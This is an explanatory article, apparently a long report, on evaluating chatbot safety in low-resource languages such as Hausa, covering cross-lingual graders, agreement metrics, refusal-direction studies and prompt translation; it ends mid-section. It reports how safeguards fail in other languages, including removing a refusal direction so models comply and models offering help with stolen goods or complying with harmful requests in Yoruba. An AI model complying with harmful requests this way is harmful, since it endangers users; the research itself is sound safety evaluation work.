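# Cross-lingual transfer in place of labelled data for AI safety evaluation

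## What cross-lingual transfer is and which labels it replaces

In cross-lingual transfer, a model learns a task from labelled examples in one language and then does the same task in another. The first is called the source language and is usually English. The second is called the target language and has few or no labels for the task. Researchers have long used transfer for tasks such as sorting reviews by sentiment or finding names in news text. In AI safety evaluation, the task is to judge whether a chatbot's answer was safe.

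Chatbots need safety testing in other languages because developers teach them what to refuse mostly in English. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, explain that models learn many languages from the mass of text in their first stage of training, while later safety training draws mainly on English data. A chatbot can therefore hold a conversation in Hausa with little training in that language on what to refuse. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety training in English does not carry over reliably. They cite work by Inuwa-Dutse in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products in Hausa as safe for people. These answers are alarming, but measuring how often they occur requires a systematic test rather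 than a handful of examples.

Pressure to run such tests grew in February 2026, when Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and several Indian firms signed a voluntary document at the India AI Impact Summit. The minister who announced it called it the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it the New Delhi Frontier Model Voluntary Commitments and describes it as the first of its kind, though nonbinding. It contains two commitments, one on publishing statistics about how people use AI and one on multilingual evaluation. The signatories recognise that "cross-lingual support is helpful for democratizing AI" (Mint, *AI Summit*, 2026) and undertake to evaluate multilingual capabilities on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts" (The Indian Express, *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge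 to evaluate AI*, 2026). They can choose which tools, benchmarks and AI systems to use.

A heading in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) presents the pair as safety commitments. The passages that the two Indian papers quote are about performance and user experience, and do not mention unsafe answers. Under that wording, a signatory could keep its promise by testing its model's fluency in Hindi and leaving out Hausa. The commitments give companies a reason to evaluate in more languages, but do not specify where the labels will come from.

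### Where human labels enter an evaluation

Suppose an evaluator must report how often a chatbot answers unsafely in Hausa, a language that tens of millions of people speak, mainly in Nigeria and Niger. She collects prompts, sends them to the chatbot, and keeps the answers. Each answer is then judged safe or unsafe under a written policy on what the chatbot must not do. The unsafe-response rate is the number of unsafe answers divided by the total number of answers, so if 80 of 1,000 answers break the policy, the rate is 8%.

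More than one step in this chain requires skilled human work. Someone has to write prompts that a Hausa speaker might type, including dangerous ones. Someone fluent then has to read the answers and judge them, and these verdicts are the native labels in the strict sense. A careful evaluator wants at least two readers per answer, plus a third when they disagree, so 1,000 answers require more than 2,000 readings. The verdicts also go out of date, because they apply to particular answers from one version of the chatbot and the next version will give different answers.

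An automatic grader can grade a million answers as easily as a thousand, but labels are still needed to train or check it. A safety classifier, which is a model that developers fine-tune on labelled examples, needs training labels before it can give any verdicts. With any type of grader, the evaluator also needs some native labels to measure how often the grader is wrong. The final division needs no labels, but any error in the prompts or the verdicts affects the percentage.

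### Three ways to do without Hausa labels

An evaluator who has too few Hausa speakers can use cross-lingual transfer at different stages of an evaluation. The choice of stage matters because each use replaces different human work and can fail independently of the others.

She can translate English test prompts into Hausa. This saves the work of writing prompts, but somebody or something must still judge the Hausa answers. *It assumes that the translated prompts still ask for the same harmful things, and that together they cover what Hausa speakers would really ask.* Bhatia and colleagues give an example of poor coverage. Tuberculosis is common in India and far less so in parts of the West, so health questions translated from English may include few of the questions that Indian users have about its symptoms and care. Of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only 2 consist entirely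 of translations from English, while 8 consist entirely of native writing, 2 consist entirely of synthetic text, and 25 mix these methods.

She can also use a grader that learned its task from labels in other languages. This replaces the fluent readers, or most of them, and it is cross-lingual transfer in the strict sense. *The assumption is that the grader's error rates in Hausa are close to those that somebody has measured in another language.*

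She can also run no Hausa test and report the English figure, which replaces the Hausa prompts, answers and verdicts. *This assumes that the chatbot breaks the policy as often in Hausa as in English.* It also relies on transfer, but inside the chatbot under evaluation, whose English safety training must also govern its Hausa answers.

If a chatbot handles Hausa badly because it saw little Hausa text in training, a grader that also saw little Hausa may well be weak on the same material. The evaluator would then miss unsafe answers where the chatbot is most likely to give them. A good grader also can't make up for bad prompts. The results are not much use if Hausa speakers would never type the prompts, and a stilted translation may lower the measured rate of unsafe answers simply because the chatbot misreads the question and replies with harmless nonsense.

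### How a grader trained on English can work in Hausa

A classifier trained on English verdicts can be useful for judging a Hausa answer because of what happens before that training.

Many safety classifiers start from a multilingual encoder, a model that turns text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A well-known one is XLM-R, which researchers at Facebook pretrained on text in about a hundred languages, including Hausa. They hid some of the words in each passage and adjusted the network until it guessed the hidden words well. This required no labels or translations. All the languages share one set of weights and one vocabulary of word fragments.

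That sharing seems to bring the languages together. To guess the missing word in "mix the powder with water and ___ it", a model needs to learn about powders, liquids and what people do with them, and the same information helps with the equivalent Hausa sentence. A network with a limited number of weights does better if it reuses one internal representation than if it builds a separate one for every language. Names, numerals and loanwords that appear in several languages also help link them. Sentences with related meanings therefore tend to get similar vectors whichever language they are in, though this tendency is usually weaker for languages with little text in the pretraining data.

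Fine-tuning comes next. The developer adds a small classification layer on top of the encoder and trains the whole on English answers that people have marked safe or unsafe. In its simplest form the layer computes a score for a text *x*:

score(*x*) = *w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*

Here *h*(*x*) is the text's vector, *w* is a set of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and the classifier calls the text unsafe when the score is above zero. Now give it *x′*, the Hausa translation of *x*. The constant cancels, and the two scores differ by

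*w* · (*h*(*x′*) − *h*(*x*)).

If the two vectors are nearly the same, this difference is small, and the Hausa text gets the same verdict as the English text unless the difference moves the score across zero.

It follows from this algebra that flagrant cases, whose English scores lie far from zero, can still be graded correctly when the two languages match only roughly, while borderline ones may not be. It also follows that the vectors have to match *in the direction of w*, which separates safe from unsafe, and not just resemble each other generally. An encoder might place a Hausa answer about a pesticide very near other texts about pesticides and still blur the difference between "drink it" and "never drink it". A search engine could tolerate that flaw, but a safety grader could not, because its job is to tell those two answers apart.

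The algebra also works only if the Hausa answer has an English counterpart of a kind the classifier has learned to judge. If the danger lies in the local name of a local product, the English training data may contain nothing similar, in which case good alignment between the languages won't help.

Transfer is zero-shot when the developer uses no labelled Hausa. "Zero" refers only to labels for the task, since the encoder has normally seen at least some *unlabelled* Hausa, and often plenty. In few-shot transfer, the developer also fine-tunes on a small number of labelled Hausa examples, perhaps a hundred. (People who work with chatbots often use "few-shot" for examples placed in the prompt, but here it always means examples used for fine-tuning.) The developer can also use source languages besides English. Lemofouet and colleagues describe CultureGuard, whose developers fine-tuned a safety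 classifier on 386,000 samples in nine languages and found zero-shot transfer to languages outside the nine.

Instead of fine-tuning a model, an evaluator can ask a general language model for the verdict. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Its ability in Hausa also comes from multilingual pretraining, so it is also uncertain whether it can draw the same distinctions in Hausa that it draws well in English.

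### What makes a language low-resource

Hausa counts as a low-resource language, a term that covers several shortages with different remedies. Mustafa and Wu criticise the literature for using the term inconsistently and separate three conditions: data scarcity (too little text for pretraining and fine-tuning), evaluation scarcity (no benchmarks built for the language) and institutional scarcity (too little research infrastructure, annotation capacity and community involvement). When considering transfer, it helps to divide the shortages slightly differently, into text, labels and annotators, because transfer can compensate for missing labels but requires text.

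Researchers estimate how much text a language has from its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or from its number of Wikipedia articles. The number of speakers does not reliably predict the amount of text. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, as Mustafa and Wu point out, but researchers still commonly class it as low-resource.

Labels for safety are scarcer than labels for other tasks. In the same review, 9 of the 10 benchmarks for general abilities such as reasoning focus on low-resource languages, compared with 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks, and much of sub-Saharan Africa hardly appears in safety evaluation. Existing labelled data may also be poorly suited to the purpose. AfriHate, for instance, is a hate-speech dataset for African languages. A classifier that catches posts insulting an ethnic group could easily miss a polite chatbot answer that recommends a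 poison, because the two don't look much alike.

Fluent speakers with the time and training to apply a safety policy are also scarce, and money alone may not be enough to find or train them quickly. Several of the benchmarks in the review needed partnerships between institutions and outside funding before labelling could begin. This shortage limits the evaluator even if she relies on transfer, since few-shot training and any check on the grader both require some native labels.

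Transfer is therefore most promising for a language with plenty of text but hardly any safety labels. It is most needed for a language that lacks both, but there the model has the least text to learn from. Hausa is probably between these two cases, since it appears in the pretraining data of models such as XLM-R, but in tiny amounts compared with English.

### How to read a grader's scores

Suppose the evaluator does find a fluent Hausa speaker to label 100 of the chatbot's answers, and then runs a grader on the same 100.

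| | Speaker: unsafe | Speaker: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader: unsafe** | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| **Grader: safe** | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If the speaker's verdicts are right, the grader flagged 14 of the 20 unsafe answers (a sensitivity of 0.70) and passed 72 of the 80 safe ones (a specificity of 0.90).

F1 for the unsafe class is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either of them is low. Recall is another name for sensitivity, 0.70 here. Precision is the share of the grader's unsafe labels that were correct, 14 of 22, or 0.64. These give an F1 of 0.67. F1 for the safe class is 0.91, and the average of the two, 0.79, is the macro F1. Papers report both unsafe-class F1 and macro F1, and a reader who confuses them will think this grader is much better or worse than it is.

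Kappa asks how much two raters agree beyond what luck would produce. The speaker and the grader agree on 86 answers out of 100, which sounds impressive until one considers how many answers are safe. The speaker calls 80% of them safe and the grader 78%. If both handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 67% of the answers anyway (0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.668). Kappa is the agreement above that level as a share of the most there could be:

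(0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) ≈ 0.58

A useless grader that called every answer safe would agree with the speaker 80% of the time, and its kappa would be exactly zero.

Researchers also calculate kappa between two human raters to check whether the labels are reliable. Mustafa and Wu scored their benchmarks from 0 to 2 on nine dimensions, and the second author rescored a sample of 12 to check the first author's work. They gave the same score in 51% of cases and came within one point in 92%. But with only three possible scores, two people picking evenly at random would come within one point 78% of the time. The 92% is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, and they were right to calculate kappa too.

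The table can also mislead about the rate of unsafe answers, which is the number the evaluator has to report. The grader flagged 22 of the 100 answers, close to the true count of 20, only because its errors happened to nearly cancel out. It missed 6 unsafe answers and raised 8 false alarms.

If the same grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, grades 1,000 answers from a safer chatbot, of which only 50 are unsafe, it catches 35 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. It flags 130 answers in total, a rate of 13% when the true rate is 5%. F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.39, and kappa from 0.58 to 0.34, because unsafe answers are rarer.

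A high F1 on someone else's test set is weak evidence that a percentage reported for Hausa is accurate, even without the errors that the change of language adds. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful, because an evaluator with good estimates of both for Hausa can correct the grader's reported rate, though she needs native labels to get those estimates.

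## Deciding whether English results can stand in for a test

Reporting the English figure takes the least work of the three ways to do without Hausa labels. If that figure were even roughly right for Hausa, the evaluator could stop there, so she should first look at languages where someone has compared the English figure with one measured in the language itself.

### How much the rates differ

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages, using Google Translate for the non-English versions. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 2.4% in Spanish and 82.9% in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. Gemma-2-9B, the most cautious of the three, went from 0.4% in English to 56.6% in Yoruba. For both models, using the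 English rate as an estimate for Yoruba would have understated compliance by a factor of more than forty. The amount of text available in a language is only a rough guide to the gap. Llama complied with 25.0% of the requests in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean, but only 10.0% in Thai, which has less text than either.

Several leading open models do much better. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), none of eight models gave harmful answers to more than 10% of translated Amharic prompts. Two of the eight have only 8 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain the low rates. But in Bengali, the same eight models ranged from 0.2% to 25.1%, and the model with the 25.1% rate had a rate of 3.0% in Chinese. The gap therefore depends on the model as well as the language. It is sometimes modest, as in a joint exercise by national safety institutes, where other languages stayed within about 10–15%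 of English.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that 35 of 259 adversarial prompts with safe answers in English got unsafe ones in Hausa. This count leaves out prompts that got unsafe answers in English, some of which may get safe answers in Hausa, so it can't give the overall rate of unsafe answers in Hausa.

Welo Data's *Global Security Blind Spots* extends the comparison to 79 languages and reports that models that look safe in English often give unsafe answers in low-resource languages. Welo Data sells multilingual training data, so it has a commercial interest in that result.

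### Separating the chatbot from the language and the prompt

These rates don't show why a chatbot does worse in a particular language. Its safety training may be weak in every language, the language may be hard for every chatbot, or a few prompts may have been translated badly. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method exam designers use to compare candidates when some questions are harder than others. Here the candidates are chatbots, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe response counts as correct.

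They took 315 prompts from a benchmark called MultiJail, each in ten languages ranging from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese. They put every prompt ten times to 61 model configurations, which produced about 1.9 million answers, and had GPT-5.2 grade them. (The 61 configurations are really 16 models, each run at up to four settings of randomness, so they are far from independent.) Then they fitted this equation:

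P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. A safe answer is likely when the chatbot's strength, in the first inner bracket, exceeds the difficulty in the second. Four of the parameters do most of the explaining:

- θ is the chatbot's general robustness, which is the same in every language.
- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English.
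- γ is the extra difficulty of the language, which is the same for every prompt.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one particular prompt in one particular language, after allowing for everything else.

The remaining two are refinements. δ adjusts a chatbot's robustness for one language, and α measures how sharply a prompt separates robust chatbots from weak ones.

Suppose a chatbot has θ = 1.5 and is given a prompt with β = 0.5 and α = 2. In English the sum is 2 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 2, so the chance of a safe answer is 88%. In another language, with δ = −0.2 and γ = 0.3, the sum falls to 1 and the chance falls to 73%. If this prompt also has τ = 1 in that language, the sum is −1 and the chance is 27%.

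Zhang and colleagues set γ, δ and τ to zero in English because English is their reference language. An evaluator can therefore learn about θ, β and α from an English test, but not about γ, δ or τ. To use the English figure for Hausa, she has to assume that γ, δ and τ are all close to zero in Hausa, or that they cancel out over her set of prompts.

The data do not easily separate γ from τ. If every prompt is harder in Javanese, the equation fits equally well whether γ is raised for Javanese or τ is raised for all 315 prompts. To deal with this, the researchers chose 40 "anchor" prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and held their τ near zero. In their simulations, this worked well when few prompts changed difficulty, but when half of them did, in a realistic mixture, 27% of the chosen anchors were wrong. The division between γ and τ is therefore somewhat uncertain,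 but this matters less to the evaluator, whose Hausa rate depends on the two together.

The estimates of τ show that an average gap can be misleading. In Javanese, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's general effect, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest values clustered in prompts about physical crimes such as theft. Some come from bad translations, such as the Bengali version of a question about hot-wiring a car, which asks how to warm it up. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so correcting the translations would leave most of the unevenness.

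### Why some chatbots did worse in English

English was the *least* safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 of Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and in its non-reasoning versions the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek's overall rate of unsafe answers was only about 3%, so the differences between English and its other languages were much smaller.

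Zhang and colleagues offer no mechanism for this, but they tested some explanations. The obvious one is that the chatbot gave a harmless answer because it didn't understand the question. They used another model to look for answers showing that Grok hadn't understood the language, and found them in 2.2% of cases. Excluding those answers changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

This check rules out only gross failures. Under its instructions, any answer that engaged with the content counted as genuine, so a chatbot that recognised the topic but missed the slang would have passed. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) has evidence of that subtler failure. On long role-play prompts written to get around safety training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 41.1 percentage points more often in Bengali than in English. Answers that were not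 refusals also scored lower for harmfulness outside English (55 out of 100, against 73 in English), which suggests that the model was worse at following the role-play. (A length limit also cut off more of the answers outside English, which may have lowered their scores further.) That explanation may apply less to Grok, because the MultiJail prompts that Zhang and colleagues print are short questions.

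Another possibility is that prompts written by English speakers work best in English. Zhang and colleagues reply that this should affect all chatbots alike, whereas the GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. That isn't conclusive, because some chatbots may handle translated text better than others. The researchers also repeated the analysis on a second benchmark, XSafety, where English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. However, eight GPT configurations joined the group and eight Grok configurations dropped out. So for at least some chatbots, whether English looks more or less safe than other languages depends on the prompts.

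The companies may have trained their chatbots towards different balances of helpfulness and safety, and the balance may shift with the language. Whatever the cause, the evaluator can't correct the English figure by adding a few points as a safety margin, because she doesn't know whether it is too high or too low. A low Hausa rate isn't very reassuring if it comes from poor comprehension, because it may rise when the next version of the chatbot understands Hausa better.

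### Predicting a language that nobody has tested

Zhang and colleagues also tried something close to what the evaluator wants to do. They hid all the answers in one language, fitted the equation to the remaining nine, and predicted how likely each chatbot was to answer each prompt safely in the hidden language. The average AUC was 0.875. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer in the hidden language had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would give 0.5.

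This score is good, but less remarkable than it looks. Several of the simpler methods scored exactly 0.5 because they needed data from the hidden language and had none. A forecast that used only each chatbot's average rate in the other languages reached 0.701. Zhang and colleagues did not try using each *prompt's* average over the other languages, which might have scored much better. Including τ made no difference, since nobody can estimate a prompt's peculiarities in a language without any answers in it. The score ranged from 0.765 to 0.910 depending on which language was hidden.

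More importantly for the evaluator, the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose the equation predicts that 95% of answers in a language will be safe. Halving every predicted probability of a safe answer would raise the forecast unsafe-response rate from 5% to 52.5% without changing the order or the AUC. The overall level depends on γ and δ, which an evaluator can't learn for a language without testing it.

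An AUC of 0.875 therefore means that results in English and eight other languages give a fair idea of which prompts and chatbots will cause problems in a tenth. The evaluator could use this to pick prompts for a short Hausa test, but not to report a percentage for Hausa, which in any case was not among the ten languages.

### Whether refusal works the same way inside the model

She might still trust the English result if she had reason to think that the chatbot refuses through the same internal mechanism in every language. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in hidden states, the vectors that a model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. Earlier work had found that refusal in English depends largely on a single direction in the space of these vectors. Wang and colleagues asked whether other languages share this direction.

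They estimated the direction as a difference between two averages:

*r* = mean of *h*(*x*) over harmful prompts − mean of *h*(*x*) over harmless prompts

Here *h*(*x*) is the hidden state for prompt *x* at a chosen layer and position. They then removed the direction from the model while it was running. If *u* is *r* scaled to length one, this means replacing every hidden state *h* with

*h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*

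so that nothing is left of *h* along *u*. When they removed the English direction, models began to comply with harmful requests in all the languages where they had previously refused. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% after removal. Adding a direction had the opposite effect. These are strong results because the researchers intervened in the model and observed the change in its answers, where a mere correlation would have left the cause open.

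However, the shared direction did not make models equally safe in every language. Wang and colleagues found that the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts are further apart in English than in other languages. A harmful prompt in another language may therefore not move the hidden state far enough along the direction for a model to refuse. Yoruba was the hardest case. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B lowered its compliance from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, but to zero in most languages.

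Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with a new dataset, LoDNA, which extends an English collection of prompts that a chatbot should refuse. For each prompt it has a literal translation, corrected by native speakers, and a localised version that the same speakers rewrote to sound natural in their community. The researchers computed *r* for English and for each of the four languages, and then asked how much of the English direction the other language retained:

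retained component = 100 × (*r*(English) · *r*(Hausa)) / (*r*(English) · *r*(English))

The result is 100% if harmful Hausa prompts differ from safe ones by as much along the English direction as English prompts do. It is zero if the Hausa and English directions are at right angles, and negative if harmful Hausa prompts lie on the harmless side of the safe ones. The table gives the figure for literal prompts at layer 16, with localised prompts in brackets.

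| Retained component (%) | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amharic** | 2.1 (1.9) | −7.4 (−7.6) | −1.2 (0.5) |
| **Hausa** | −0.6 (−2.9) | −1.6 (−3.7) | 1.0 (−2.2) |
| **Swahili** | −7.4 (−7.7) | 27.3 (27.7) | −1.1 (−2.3) |
| **Twi** | 3.7 (2.4) | 5.8 (4.9) | 8.6 (6.6) |

Eleven of the twelve pairs are below 10%, and about half are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, at 27%. This is the product of two numbers: the cosine between the English and Swahili directions (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones), which is 0.46, and the length of the Swahili difference relative to the English one, which is about 59%. Oppong and colleagues don't explain why the exception occurs in Llama and not in the other models, but it shows that a language can keep some of the English signal in one model and lose it in another of similar size.

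### From hidden states to answers

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues altered the hidden states and observed the effect on the answers, while Oppong and colleagues measured how far harmful prompts shift the hidden states without intervention.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, shows how both can be right. She repeated the experiments of Wang and colleagues on Qwen2.5-14B with three new languages. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The Bashkir refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01. Yet when Ivanova added the English direction to the model's hidden states, compliance in Bashkir fell from 88% to 41%. The English direction could still produce refusals in Bashkir, but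 harmful Bashkir prompts rarely activated it. Users cannot edit hidden states, so the evaluator should care more about how the model responds to prompts without this intervention. All three studies give her reason to worry about those responses in low-resource languages.

It is unclear how much can be concluded from the Hausa figures, because the retained components in the table all come from layer 16, and a signal may exist elsewhere in the model. Ivanova, for example, took her main measurement at layer 30 but found that the Bashkir direction matched the English one best around layers 35 to 40.

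The choice of safe prompts is a bigger problem. Oppong and colleagues took their safe English prompts from one dataset, their safe Hausa, Swahili and Amharic prompts from versions of another, and their safe Twi text from a collection of translated sentences. The English and Hausa directions may therefore differ partly because the safe texts differ in subject and style. Wang and colleagues avoided this by translating the same prompts into every language. They also kept only the harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse, whereas Oppong and colleagues averaged over all their harmful prompts, including any the model would have answered.

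A control language would have helped show how much these choices matter. Oppong and colleagues argue that none exists for African languages, because developers do not safety-train models of this size in those languages. German could still have been used to check the method, since Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refuses reliably in German. A low score in German as well would have suggested that the datasets were the cause.

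Oppong and colleagues also examined behaviour by calculating the probability that a model starts its answer with a standard refusal such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". The average was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. They conclude that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases, but this reads too much into the number, because there are many other ways to refuse. In one of their examples, Llama responds to a Swahili request for help with a fake bank account by saying it cannot open accounts. The native speaker treats this as a safe response in their note, but a list of stock phrases could easily miss it.

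A model can also fail to refuse without giving an unsafe answer. Qwen2.5 mistook a Twi prompt for Wolof and replied in French, and Mistral answered an Amharic prompt with strings that are not Amharic words. Neither reply would break most safety policies. Other failures clearly would, such as Mistral's offer in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods. The evaluator can't determine from the hidden states how often each kind of failure occurs.

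The size of the retained component doesn't reliably rank languages by refusal probability. Averaged over the models, the probability of a standard refusal to literal prompts was 3.57% in Hausa and 0.22% in Swahili, although Hausa retained almost nothing of the English direction in any model and Swahili had the highest figure in the table. The averages may hide a higher refusal probability for Swahili in Llama alone, but the mismatch is a reason not to use the retained component to predict unsafe answers.

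The tested versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 have 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial systems, and larger models may represent Hausa better. If the chatbot is a commercial product, the evaluator usually can't see its hidden states. Measurements of hidden states are most useful for explaining a failure that a test has already found and for giving her reason to be suspicious of an untested language.

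### Choosing which languages to test

Evidence from Italian suggests that an evaluator should test a model in another language even if the developer says its safety training now carries over. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, fine-tuned small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 on safety examples, either in English only or in English and Italian. Most of the models were less safe in Italian than in English. The English-only training sometimes failed to improve the Italian answers, and it made some models worse. Adding Italian examples did not reliably help, and the bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other methods. Careful prompting generally helped. If results are this erratic in Italian, which has plenty of text and close ties to English, an update to a chatbot's English safety training is a reason to repeat the Hausa test, even if an earlier version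 passed.

Nobody can test thousands of languages thoroughly, so evaluators have to choose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives advice on this choice in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Its criteria are the number of speakers, the diversity of language families and scripts, low-resource status, threats in the region, and the chance that attackers will exploit weak coverage. The brief concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious cyberattacks, but much of its advice on choosing languages also applies to ordinary chatbot safety.

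The Forum derives three levels of effort from these: full evaluation for a set of high-priority languages, basic evaluation for some others, and a minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, together with targeted research. For attempts to break a chatbot's safeguards, it recommends covering more languages than ordinary use would justify, because an attacker can pick any language, however few people speak it.

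Because availability of resources is one of the criteria for full evaluation, the scheme could give the least testing to the languages where Wang and colleagues and Ivanova found the highest rates. Hausa might qualify for full evaluation by its number of speakers but for no more than the floor by its resources. Low-resource status isn't a dependable guide by itself either. The same model had a rate of 24.7% in Belarusian and 92.0% in Tajik, and Llama did worse in Korean than in Thai. Belarusian may benefit from its closeness to Russian, so it is worth checking whether a language has a well-resourced relative. Evaluators should also include a few languages they expect to be fine, because testing only those they expect to be worst teaches them little about the rest.

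For languages at the bottom of the list, a very small pilot is better than an assumption. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the three models complied with between 57% and 83% of requests in Yoruba. If Hausa were as bad, a fluent speaker who read ten answers would very probably find several unsafe ones, and the language would move up the list. Ten safe answers are much weaker evidence, because they are compatible with a true rate of unsafe answers of up to about 26% at the usual 95% confidence. With 100 answers, all of them safe, that limit drops to about 3%, provided that the prompts resemble what people would really ask.

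The Forum also advises testing the model and the finished product separately. A product often has a filter around the model that blocks dangerous requests or answers, and a good English score may depend largely on a filter that works poorly in Hausa. An evaluator who tests only the product can't tell whether the model or the filter failed, so the developer won't know which to fix.

The Forum also recommends reporting results for each language instead of merging them into one score. If the results are 3% in nineteen languages and 80% in one, the average is about 7%, which would look tolerable to a reader who saw only the average. Evaluators should list any language they did not test as untested instead of substituting the English figure.

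## Obtaining test prompts in the target language

An evaluator testing a chatbot in Hausa needs several hundred Hausa prompts, most of them harmful. She can machine-translate an English set, have Hausa speakers correct the translation, have them rewrite it as localised prompts that fit life in northern Nigeria, or have them write new prompts. More human work brings the test closer to what Hausa speakers would ask, but tends to make the results harder to compare with English.

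| Method | Human work | Comparison with English | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine translation** | Almost none | Prompt by prompt, where the meaning survives | Local harms, and any prompt the translation garbles |
| **Corrected translation** | A few minutes per prompt | Prompt by prompt | Local harms |
| **Localised rewriting** | More, from people who know the place well | Approximate, since details and sometimes severity change | Harms with no English counterpart |
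| **Writing from the start** | The most | Only if each prompt also has an English version | Whatever the writers didn't think of |

Writing 1,000 new prompts in the target language could cost only $2,100 more than correcting 1,000 translated ones. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) paid 50 annotators $18 an hour to edit, write and label test material in seven Southeast Asian languages. At that wage, if correcting a translated prompt takes three minutes and writing a new one takes ten, 1,000 corrected prompts cost $900 and 1,000 new ones cost $3,000. Unlike native labels, the prompts can also be reused for the next version of the chatbot. Finding suitable annotators may be harder than paying them. Tasawong and colleagues could not find any who met their requirements for Brunei, Laos, Cambodia or East Timor.

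### How translation can spoil a test

A translation error can make a harmful prompt harmless. For example, "How do I cook the books at my shop?" is a request for help with falsifying accounts, but a literal translation could turn it into a question about boiling books. The chatbot replies that books aren't food, the grader correctly marks the answer safe, and the evaluator counts it as a safe response even though the chatbot never received the harmful request.

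If harmless prompts always get safe answers, the effect on the unsafe-response rate is easy to calculate:

measured rate = (1 − *e*) × true rate

Here *e* is the share of prompts that have lost their harmful meaning, and the true rate is the rate correct translations would give. If a quarter of the prompts have lost their harmful meaning and the true rate is 20%, the evaluator measures 15%. The chatbot then looks safer in the languages that translation software handles worst. Complicated prompts may be especially likely to lose their meaning. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a finding by Shukla and colleagues that composite harms often change meaning in translation.

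Translation can also soften a prompt without changing its subject. Tasawong and colleagues therefore allowed their editors to make the wording ruder where a real user would be rude.

A language model may also refuse to translate harmful prompts. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, prepared prompts in seven African languages, including Hausa and Yoruba. They used Google Translate for six, but it did not reliably keep the accents and dots that Yoruba spelling needs. Commercial language models often refused to translate the prompts, so for Yoruba the team used a small open model adapted to African languages. An evaluator whose translation model refuses some prompts should check which ones are missing from the output, because they may well be the most harmful.

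Even a perfect translation of an English test set contains only what the original contained. English benchmarks include few slurs, scams or taboos from places where their writers have never lived. One of the English prompts that Akinode and colleagues started from is a request for a guide to cheating in online exams. A Nigerian student might instead ask how to forge a WAEC result, the school-leaving certificate that Nigerian universities and employers ask for. Translating the first prompt would not produce the second, and a chatbot could refuse the first but help with the second because it doesn't recognise the term "WAEC".

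Tasawong and colleagues measured this gap by comparing the vocabulary of the English versions of prompts that Southeast Asian speakers had written with that of prompts from existing English benchmarks. Of the 2,851 distinct words in the speakers' prompts, 1,368 (48%) did not appear in the benchmark prompts. Many were names of festivals, dishes and places, such as Songkran and laksa. New words are only a rough sign of new harms, since a question about a festival can be innocent, but they show how much of local life an imported prompt set leaves out.

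### How LinguaSafe corrects and localises translations

Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, tried to reduce both problems on a large scale. Their dataset has about 45,000 entries in 12 languages, from English and Chinese to Malay and Bengali. It combines native text, translations, and what they call transcreations, which are close to localised prompts.

Suppose the English prompt asks how to sneak into a Lakers game without paying 100 dollars. Google Translate or a language model first produces a Malay version, which probably still mentions the Lakers and dollars.

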